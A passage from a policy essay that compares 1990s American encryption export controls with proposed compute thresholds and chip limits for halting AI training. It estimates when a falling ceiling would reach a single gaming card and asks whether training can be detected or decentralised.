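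That formula would be a bad measure of AI training. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the generation released in 2025, does about 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but only about 1.6 × 10^12 at the high precision the formula counts. With the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors, it scores about 0.5, which is under the 2006 limit. A training threshold can become obsolete in the same way if developers switch to a kind of arithmetic its drafters did not anticipate.

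### Thresholds that rise and thresholds that fall

The computer limit affected fewer people each time it was raised. Applications for export licences fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, after the 1996 revision. Companies welcomed the increases, and the remaining staff could concentrate on fewer and larger machines.

Some AI thresholds face the same pressure to rise. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that a fixed threshold catches more models each year because developers keep spending more on training. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025. Its median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI counts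 only notable models, and well below the frontier the total can be several times higher. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

A regulator who wants to watch only the few largest developers can raise the computation threshold, but MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a more capable model, however little computation that takes. The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would have to keep falling as training methods improved, and each reduction would cover people with smaller machines who had not needed permission before.

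The two policies also need different evidence. Officials could justify raising the computer limit by pointing to products on sale. To lower a training threshold by the right amount, regulators would have to know how much training methods had improved, including methods that developers kept secret. A research ban makes this harder. If most researchers obeyed it, published progress might nearly stop, and regulators would see little reason to lower the threshold while someone who ignored the ban kept improving training methods in private.

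### When the ceiling reaches one graphics card

A simple calculation shows how soon a falling ceiling would reach a single home computer. Take a graphics card that can do 2 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and suppose that its owner trains on it all year and gets 40 per cent of its top speed, since some time always goes on moving data. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the card performs

2 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP a year.

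A card-year is the amount of computation one card does in a year. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin at training runs of 10^22 FLOP, or about four card-years. The ceiling would be 10^24 FLOP, or about 400 card-years.

Now suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and that the authorities lower the ceiling to match. After *t* years the ceiling is 400 / 3^t card-years. It reaches one card-year when 3^t = 400, which gives

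t = log 400 / log 3 ≈ 5.5 years.

The card in this example is realistic. Using the RTX 5090's speed of 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second instead moves the date by only about two weeks. The RTX 5090 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training of its V3 model, and using that higher speed brings the date forward by about eight months.

The rate of progress matters much more. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the date if the authorities start lowering the ceiling from 10^24 FLOP in January 2027. The last row is a hypothetical case of much faster progress.

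| Card speed (FLOP a second) | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until one card-year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 3-fold | 5.4 | Mid-2032 |
| 4.2 × 10^14 (8-bit) | 3-fold | 4.8 | Late 2031 |
| 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 10.0 | End of 2036 |
| 2.1 × 10^14 | 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 | Mid-2030 |
| 2.1 × 10^14 | 10-fold | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |

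The mid-2032 date is not a forecast. The data behind the threefold figure end before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training that tests of text prediction do not capture. The data also end before AI systems began doing a growing share of AI research. Both are reasons to think progress may now be faster than threefold, though neither is enough to estimate how much faster.

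Home computers will also improve. The RTX 5090 is about 27 per cent faster at 16-bit training arithmetic than the RTX 4090 of late 2022. If new cards keep improving at that pace, the ceiling falls to one card-year about six months earlier than it would without those gains.

Other limits in MIRI's draft would fall to the level of a single card sooner. At the threefold rate, the 10^23 ceiling on further training of existing models would fall to one card-year in 3.3 years, and the 10^22 threshold for monitoring would do so in a little over one year. The limit on hardware outside monitored buildings is 16 H100s, which equals about 76 of these cards, and it would fall to one card in about four years. A government that followed the draft would therefore have to decide what to do about gaming PCs well before one of them could complete a forbidden training run.

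### What the calculation leaves out

The card may not have enough memory. By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the best result from a fixed amount of computation by training on about 20 fragments of text for each weight in the model. By that rule, one card-year of computation would suit a model with about 4.7 billion weights. Training it with standard methods would take about 75 gigabytes of fast memory, and the RTX 5090 has 32. The owner could still use the card by training a model of 2 billion weights on more text, or by keeping some of the numbers used in training in the PC's slower main memory. Either option would reduce what the card-year achieves, so the real date would be somewhat later.

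At the start of the period, the difficulty is the links between cards. Four hundred cards have plenty of memory in total, but they have to exchange results constantly, and gaming cards do this several times more slowly than H100s. Someone who bought 400 cards could not count on finishing a 10^24 run in a year, and pooling machines in different homes would add further problems. This obstacle shrinks as the ceiling falls, because a run that fits on one card needs no links.

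The calculation also assumes that methods improve as much for small models as for large ones. If some improvements help only at a scale far beyond one card, home computers will become dangerous more slowly than the average trend implies.

A successful research ban would lengthen the wait most. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, so if a threefold gain took two years instead of one, the ceiling would take nearly 11 years to reach one card-year. If it took four years, the wait would be almost 22. Slower home computers could not easily add that much delay. But a ban would not remove methods researchers had already published, and developers could keep combining and refining them for some time with runs too small for anyone to monitor.

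## Whether training can be detected where encryption could not

Until the ceiling on training falls to the level of a single graphics card, inspectors have an advantage that officials lacked in the 1990s, because a large training run is easy to detect. A PC running PGP encrypted a message in a fraction of a second and looked like any other PC, whereas a frontier training run occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Defenders of limits on AI training usually argue that the comparison with encryption fails here, and for data centres they are right, but the difference shrinks as smaller machines become sufficient for training.

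### Four properties of computing power

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the fullest case in 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy the first two, but computing power comes from physical machines, and the paper lists four properties that make it easier to govern:

- **Detectability.** A large run often takes thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, and a great deal of electricity.
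- **Excludability.** A government can keep a chip away from someone, because a chip is a physical object.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can measure and verify how much computing power someone has.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Encryption gave officials little they could detect in advance or restrict. An eavesdropper could often tell that a message was encrypted, since PGP put a plain-text label at the top, but nothing about the sender's computer showed beforehand that it would be used for encryption. Officials could not have kept computers from PGP's users without keeping them from everyone. They could measure key length exactly, but longer keys required no scarce resource that they could ration. The supply of processors was already concentrated, since Intel made most of those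 in PCs, but this did not help officials because any processor that could run a spreadsheet could also encrypt.

Data centres fit the description much better. They use so much power that outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity from its electricity supply. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. An estimate based on press reports of OpenAI's computing spending is broadly similar.

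Finding all the hardware is harder than finding the biggest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists over 500 systems from public data but estimates that these are only 10 to 20 per cent of what exists. Inspectors could do better by demanding sales records, but they would need to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed one per cent of that, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, those chips working together at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

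Inspectors also have to tell training from other work on the same chips. According to MIRI, the researchers Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have built a classifier that does this from measurements such as memory use and power consumption, without reading the owner's data. It was designed for the high-end chips used in data centres. To use anything similar on home computers, a government would need a monitor in every one it wanted to check.

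Of the four properties, home computers have only a concentrated supply to a useful degree. An RTX 5090 gaming card draws up to 575 watts, about a third as much as a hairdryer, and a demanding game can use nearly all of that, so high power use isn't by itself a sign of training. Millions of people already own gaming cards, so it is too late to restrict who can have one. Anyone can look up how fast a card is, but its speed doesn't show what the owner does with it. The supply is concentrated because Nvidia designs most gaming cards, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the current ones, along with the processors for many of the world's phones.

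Sastry and colleagues do not claim that their case extends to home computers. By "AI chips" they mean data-centre hardware, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They also warn that some specialised systems, such as military ones, could be dangerous despite needing little computation, and that governments would have to control those in some other way.

### The distance from a data centre to a home

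Marin, a project that began at Stanford, shows how much hardware and power a training run just above MIRI's ceiling needs. It started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026 and is publishing its code, data and progress during the run. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the computation at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, spread over three months on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips each. Together, the 792 chips are roughly as fast as 2,000 H100s and draw about 1.3 megawatts, as much as a thousand American homes. The project depended on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

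This is a small run by commercial standards. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI, which published Lee's analysis, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the Atlanta site would reach MIRI's ceiling in about an hour and a half.

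A home user cannot make up the difference by running one card for longer, because it would need 400 years to reach MIRI's ceiling. Long before then, the owner would do better to start again with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. But if a halt slowed improvements in chips and methods, waiting for them would gain less and longer runs would become more worthwhile.

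Individual chips differ far less than whole installations do. Material accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. A critic objected online that gaming cards were the right comparison, because they would be the first consumer products to come near the limit. A MIRI researcher who had helped write the passage replied that the figure referred to ordinary processors. The researcher said the gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards was not a thousandfold and probably not even tenfold.

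The H100 is nearly five times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and has two and a half times as much fast memory. It costs at least $30,000, while the RTX 5090 launched at $2,000, so the gaming card gives more arithmetic per dollar. Data centres pay extra largely for memory and fast links between chips.

The same researcher pointed out that Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI work that often come within a factor of three of its data-centre chips, and expected the treaty to control them. The researcher thought a ban on the best consumer cards would be tolerable, but a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible. MIRI's draft leaves the exact boundary to the treaty's technical body, which would have to draw it between products that differ by small factors. Companies would have a reason to design cards that fall just below it.

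The most quoted estimate for consumer hardware is that training one frontier model would require linking about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The estimate comes from Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and Scott Alexander (2026) reports it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many machines, but could not do so secretly.

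He does not say how large a run or how much wasted effort the estimate assumes, but a rough check gives a similar result. Suppose the world has five billion smartphones and 1.5 billion PCs in use, and that they average 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Together they could perform about 10^22 operations a second. Suppose also that slow links and idle time waste nine-tenths of that. Over 100 days, 5 per cent of the machines would then perform

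0.05 × 10^22 × 0.1 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The figures for speed and waste are guesses, and nobody has trained a large model on phones. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a model from the end of 2026 would probably need a larger share of the world's devices.

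The same assumptions look much less reassuring for a training run at MIRI's ceiling, which would need about one device in 9,000, or some 750,000 ordinary phones and PCs. A few thousand of the best gaming cards could do the same work if their owners could coordinate them efficiently.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have already trained models on scattered machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody coordinates the whole. Inspectors can hold the organisation responsible for a distributed run, but may have no one to approach about a fully decentralised one.

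Distributing a frontier training run would do little to shrink a large company's physical footprint. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run split between 23 sites, which would still need a new data centre near a gas-fired power plant at each site and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre to connect them. Smaller runs are more of a concern. In a paper that MIRI summarises, Rahman concludes that distributed training could get round rules based only on the size of a site, and recommends adding chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

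The main technical problem is that the machines have to keep exchanging results. A data centre's links carry hundreds of gigabits a second, but a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training DeepSeek's V3 model over home connections with the simplest method would take 5,000 years, because the run needs about 235,000 exchanges and each would take eight days.

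Researchers have reduced the problem by letting machines work alone for longer between exchanges and by compressing what they send. Both can make training less efficient. In one set of experiments, using eight groups of machines instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI estimates, by simple extrapolation, that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

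The best evidence on consumer hardware is Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained it over ordinary internet connections in 40 days. Each machine held only one part of the model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained in the usual way.

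Judging by the project's speed figures, the machines together had about the computing power of 40 H100s. Training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP (six operations per weight for each of the 500 billion fragments of text). So volunteers with consumer cards have already passed MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

The largest decentralised run is *Covenant-72B* (2026), with 72 billion weights. Anyone could join, but participants needed data-centre chips. Training used about 1.1 trillion fragments of text, which implies nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares these runs with larger ones, using Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

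| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Hardware | Multiple of MIRI's 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer cards | 0.03 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 5 × 10^23 | AI chips at scattered sites | 0.5 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 AI chips in 11 racks | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | About 25,000 AI chips | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | More than 100,000 AI chips | 500 |

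Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, which matches Alexander's figure of 0.1 per cent for the largest decentralised run compared with frontier training. The largest run on mostly consumer graphics cards took about a twenty-thousandth of Grok 4's computation.

Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubted that they would, because the networks would run short of machines.

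One precedent for a volunteer network is Folding@home, which simulates proteins on computers lent by the public. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training network that fast could do a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's. Bitcoin is a more favourable comparison because its miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. However, miners earn money from their machines, and a training network would need to offer a similar reward. From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably would not reach the frontier this decade.

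MIRI's ceiling is much closer. A decentralised run would reach it with about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, which would take about three months at twentyfold annual growth. A network as fast as Folding@home would reach 20 times the ceiling, or about three and a half times after allowing for the sixfold loss of efficiency.

Volunteer training networks have so far been easy to find because they recruit in public. Pluralis publishes a dashboard of its training run and uses its own servers to control which machines may join, so a government could order the company to stop. An order would achieve less if volunteers could continue training with the published software and without a central organiser, as PGP's users continued using the program while its author was under investigation.

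### When the danger is a fixed level of ability

Most of these comparisons measure consumer hardware against the frontier, which makes sense for a government worried about falling behind a rival. But if AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of ability, what matters is when ordinary machines reach that level, however far ahead the best data centres are. This is the strongest objection to relying on detection, because the better methods and faster chips that advance the frontier also make existing abilities easier to reproduce on ordinary machines.

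The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described both trends in 2024. Rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier while abilities below it continued to spread. Epoch AI concludes that rules relying on large data centres don't work for models small enough for decentralised training. That size limit rises as the networks grow, while the computation needed for any given ability falls, so sooner or later the ability can be trained outside the reach of those rules.

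OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. At the threefold rate of progress, training an equally good model at the end of 2026 would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what Covenant-72B used.

But Covenant-72B is weaker than GPT-4 and broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. On the threefold trend, nearly three years of progress should have cut the computation by a factor of about 20, but the Covenant team cut it by less than half. The inefficiency of training over the internet may explain part of the gap, and the team may have cared more about showing that the network worked than about using the best data. The trend describes what the best developers can do, and people with less skill or worse data may be years behind it. That gives governments more time, but the best developers' methods tend to spread eventually.

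How much a fixed level matters depends on the danger. Defenders with a better model may be able to find and repair flaws before someone with a home-trained model can exploit them, so progress at the frontier offers some protection against hacking. A better model is less help against someone who has learned to make a dangerous pathogen. It may be no help against the superhuman AI that MIRI fears, and MIRI's halt would stop progress at the frontier anyway.

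In a 2026 paper that MIRI summarises, Peter Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long, because hardware may spread too widely, algorithms may become too efficient, or someone may release a model that can automate AI research. He recommends that governments start now to track chips and develop ways to verify an agreement. These measures would help most while dangerous training still needs chips that governments can track.

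### Limiting the supply of ordinary chips

Plan A would respond by limiting how many consumer chips the world makes. According to Alexander, governments would leave consumer hardware alone unless production was on course to reach about twice its present level. At the current growth rate, that would happen in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make it happen sooner. Governments would then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips to be redesigned so that they are bad at training, or do both. People could still buy a phone or laptop without a licence, but might pay more for it.

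The trigger is meant to stop anyone from quietly acquiring the computing power of 5 to 10 per cent of today's devices. It would do much less to stop them from reaching a fixed level of AI ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices today would take about one device in a thousand after four years. Keeping production at half of what it would otherwise be would delay that by less than eight months. The cap therefore depends on Plan A's other measures to slow the improvement of algorithms.

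Chip factories are the natural place to enforce a cap. Modern plants cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, and very few companies can run the most advanced ones, so nobody could quickly or secretly build an alternative supply. CNAS (2026) quotes a claim, echoed by TSMC's chief executive, that the bottleneck for AI chips was TSMC's supply of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) rather than electricity. It adds that chipmakers hesitate to expand because they have lost money in past booms.

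*Introducing Plan A* lists joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new chips as the agreement's first step, followed by locating all existing chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests an international registry of AI chips. Alexander compares Plan A's rules with those for addictive medicines, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and large companies own them.

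The United States never tried to restrict encryption by capping the speed of PCs, and a cap would not have helped, because even a slow PC could encrypt. A cap on the speed of consumer chips would do more to limit AI training, but it would not remove the machines already in people's homes. It would also affect everyone who buys a phone or a computer, whereas a limit on AI chips mostly affects a few large companies.

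Slower progress in algorithms would delay the danger on both old and new machines, but limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on chips. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses a version of the plan that would mainly limit computing power instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. That is probably true for data centres, but if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, home computers would become dangerous sooner, and governments would then have the harder task of controlling them.

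### Models that already exist

Detection is of very little use once someone has released a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. A reply of 1,000 word fragments from a model with 8 billion weights takes about 1.6 × 10^13 operations. An RTX 5090 can do that much arithmetic in under a tenth of a second, although moving the weights through memory makes the reply take a few seconds. In practice, running the model is much like encrypting a message with PGP, because the user needs a file and an ordinary computer, and nobody outside can tell what the machine is doing.

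Adapting a model is nearly as easy. Training the same model further on 10 million fragments of new text takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The card can do this in less than two hours, and the job fits in its memory with common methods that train a small set of added weights. MIRI's threshold for monitoring is 20,000 times higher.

According to Alexander, Plan A would not try to find open-weight models that people already have, but it would ban training new ones after 2030. He thinks companies might have stopped releasing them by then anyway, since few would spend $10 billion on a model and give it away. In reply to a critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's creators said the plan "would still work OK" without the ban.

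The answer depends on what the released models could do. In mid-2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held. Home users could therefore download models with these abilities years before they could train a comparable model themselves. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the release. It has a better chance of doing so than it had with encryption, because a company has to train a frontier model in a data centre that inspectors can find, while Phil Zimmermann could write PGP on a home computer.

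## What counted as failure, and who opposed the controls

The argument from the crypto wars assumes that the encryption controls failed, which is the usual view and the one Woodward and Rogoyski take. But people can mean different things by failure, and the controls did much better by some standards than by others.

### Three standards of success

- Stopping everyone: the control fails if even one determined person or government gets the technology.
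- Stopping most people: the control succeeds if the technology stays rare, even though some determined people have it.
- Buying time: the control succeeds if the technology spreads later than it otherwise would, and someone uses the delay to prepare.

Whether controls on nuclear weapons failed, for example, depends heavily on the standard used. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. North Korea built a bomb despite the controls, but dozens of other countries could have built one and did not, and few people would call that a failure.

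### How the encryption controls did

The best evidence from the time comes from a 1996 National Research Council committee, which understood the export rules as meant to keep strong encryption from anyone whose messages American intelligence might want to read. The controls never stopped everyone in that group. Major powers designed their own ciphers, which no rule about American products could prevent. The committee thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption software, and surveyors had already found hundreds of foreign encryption products.

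The controls did better at stopping most people. The committee concluded that they had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies sold more than half of the world's information technology, and the rules clearly limited their sales of encryption abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. A government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in, so most foreigners who wanted encryption needed a separate program, which was less convenient. Large businesses were also wary of free software with no established company behind it.

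Some of the foreign products were also badly made. The committee read brochures and manuals and found a British program that accepted single-character keys and an Israeli one with a vendor-supplied "super-password". The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

The difference between having a program and using it may explain why officials pursued Phil Zimmermann. The committee wrote that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million copies might.

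The committee was less sure that the rules had caused the low use of encryption. Few people used it in the United States either, where the law allowed any key length, so many may not have cared about it. Later history supports this explanation. In 2015, fifteen years after the government stopped restricting most encryption exports, most of the web pages that people loaded in Firefox were still unencrypted.

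But the United States is a poor comparison, because the export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption on disk and offered a weaker version for download, and far more Americans had the download. Microsoft arranged to ship a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption to every country, including the United States. Domestic buyers could replace the weak component, but the committee expected that many wouldn't. The FBI told the committee that the export rules may well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States.

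It is harder to judge how long the controls delayed encryption, because nobody knows how quickly it would have spread without them. The dates do fit Vermeer's view that the controls slowed ordinary users but not motivated ones. American companies could not freely export strong mass-market software until January 2000, nearly nine years after PGP appeared, so a delay of several years for ordinary users is plausible.

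The committee also judged the controls "reasonably effective" at containing American encryption hardware, which officials could treat much like other munitions, but it expected much more trouble with software. The hardware finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to control AI chips, although American encryption hardware was a far smaller business than AI chips are.

### Lost sales and lost trust

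Even a control that slows a technology can do more harm than good. In the 1990s, the harm companies talked about most was lost sales. The committee collected estimates from three industry groups: the Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project.

| Group | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993, from another organisation's survey |
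| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Company revenue at risk in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion a year | Possible losses on encryption products in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion a year | Possible losses on related computer systems in 2000 |

All of the figures came from groups that wanted the rules relaxed, and only the smallest covers losses that had already happened. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum market size of a few hundred million dollars a year, which was not an estimate of lost sales. Even a single lost sale was hard to attribute to the controls, because the customer might have chosen a foreign supplier for its price. Vermeer finds "some evidence" of significant harm to the American software industry, but he cites the same committee, which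 mostly described a risk to companies that still led the world.

Industry groups said that the controls were useless and that they were costing billions. Both claims can be true only where customers switched to foreign suppliers. When a German bank bought strong encryption from Brokat instead of Netscape, an American firm lost a sale and the control failed. The control would have worked if the bank had settled for Netscape's weak version, but then Netscape would have kept the sale. So the more sales American companies actually lost to foreign encryption, the less the controls achieved.

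Officials also lost the trust of the companies they regulated. They could refuse a licence on secret grounds, so a company often did not learn what it had done wrong. The NSA reported that most decisions took a few weeks at most, but it counted from the formal application, while companies also counted the long negotiations beforehand. Some firms would criticise the rules to the committee only in confidence, because they feared officials would treat their next application unfavourably.

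The NSA was blamed for decisions that other officials had made. In one case the State Department held up encryption for an American bank's branch in China because of China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract. According to Vermeer, the animosity towards the government, especially the NSA, has lasted.

### The flaws of 2015

The controls also left weak encryption in products long after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK in the software that protects web traffic. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* credits the discovery to Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, a French research institute, and a team he worked with.

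A browser opens a secure connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. In the 1990s, programmers included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to satisfy the American rules, and many servers still accepted them in 2015. An attacker who intercepted the connection could change the browser's opening message to request one of these methods, and the server would then send a weak 512-bit key. As Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains, many browsers accepted this key even though they had never asked for it.

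A 512-bit key belongs to a different kind of cipher from the 40-bit and 128-bit keys described earlier, and it is weaker than its length suggests. An attacker can break it by finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 512-bit number, without trying every key. By 2015 anyone could do that with about $100 of rented computing and then impersonate the website.

On 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's own, still supported the weak keys, according to *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). The share fell to 6.5 per cent a week later and to 1.8 per cent by March 2016. These figures count servers that accepted weak keys, and nobody knows how many were attacked.

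Threatpost reported that researchers found a similar flaw, Logjam, two months after FREAK. In 2016 they found DROWN, which exploited an obsolete version of the same web security software and at first affected a third of servers. Vermeer adds that export-grade encryption contributed to flaws discovered in 2023 in a radio system that police and emergency services use in many countries.

AFP's *Newly found online security flaw stems from 1990s* (2015) quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped to coordinate the announcement of FREAK, as writing that encryption backdoors "will always turn around and bite you". The lesson for AI depends on the kind of control. A remote shut-off built into every chip could outlive its purpose and become a danger, as the weak keys did, but a limit on the size of training runs would leave no such mechanism in people's computers.

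### Whether a halt has to stop everyone

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's treaty, believes that a single project that builds superhuman AI without enough caution could cause human extinction. If that is right, a halt has to stop everyone, and the encryption precedent is discouraging, because the controls worked best on people who cared little about encryption and worst on foreign governments and other determined users. Nobody trains a large AI model without caring about it, and most people would never train one whatever the law said, so a halt would achieve little by stopping them.

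A supporter of the halt can answer that "everyone" is a much smaller group for AI, since only a few companies and governments can train a frontier model. American software companies mostly obeyed the export rules even while they campaigned against them. If most of the companies that train large models also obeyed a halt, inspectors could concentrate on the rest. This answer gets weaker as home computers become powerful enough to train such models.

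The halt would have to stop everyone, but the team wants it to last only until researchers know how to build superhuman AI safely, which may take years. The team argues that even a partial agreement would help, because countries outside it could not easily replace worn-out chips, and a country with little computing power would need many years of research to make up the difference.

But the team concedes that a partial agreement could make a disaster more likely, because the most careful countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. The encryption controls carried no comparable danger, because a foreigner who got PGP early did not put the whole world at risk.

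Dean Ball, a policy researcher, takes the opposite view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that absolute control over AI development is probably out of reach and that governments should aim for "a modicum of order". He would concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, which would give the government a preview of abilities that many more people, including criminals, will soon have.

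If the goal is delay, the encryption controls are a better precedent than their reputation suggests. By regulating a limited number of American companies, the government probably delayed the mass use of strong encryption for years, though it didn't stop determined users. A similar delay in the spread of AI hacking tools could give defenders time to repair their systems. It would do little to reassure someone who expects the first superhuman model to be fatal.

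People may therefore agree entirely about what happened in the 1990s and still disagree about the precedent, because they differ on whether the danger comes from one model or from many people having similar ones.

### How the government lost the argument

Businesses, researchers and civil-liberties groups opposed the controls for different reasons. Software companies wanted foreign customers. Cryptographers wanted to publish their work and thought escrow was unsafe. Civil-liberties groups objected to government access to private messages. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after pollsters described it to them. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the export rules.

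Encryption also protected the people the government was trying to protect. The 1996 committee concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. It heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to supply that office with encryption.

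Officials could not settle the argument by appealing to secret evidence. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy without the classified details. The council warned that secrecy would breed distrust, and that a policy far out of line with the market would provoke resistance and might harm the police and intelligence agencies more than a moderate one would. Tech Monitor reported that the committee opposed promoting escrow aggressively right away but thought some pilot projects were worthwhile.

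American diplomats also spent the late 1990s trying to win support for escrow abroad, because criminals could otherwise buy foreign products that had no escrow. In March 1997 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, published guidelines that let governments seek access to encrypted data but did not recommend escrow. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement refused Washington's request for easier export terms on products with key recovery.

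France and Britain had been among the most sympathetic governments. France had set up a system in which users of strong encryption would leave their keys with approved third parties, but in January 1999 it announced that it would drop the system. Britain gave up its plans for compulsory escrow the same year, and in June Germany declared its support for freely available encryption. Police in these countries also wanted to read criminals' messages, but companies there wanted to trade online, and the governments had little reason to help Washington read their citizens' mail.

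### Who would oppose limits on AI training

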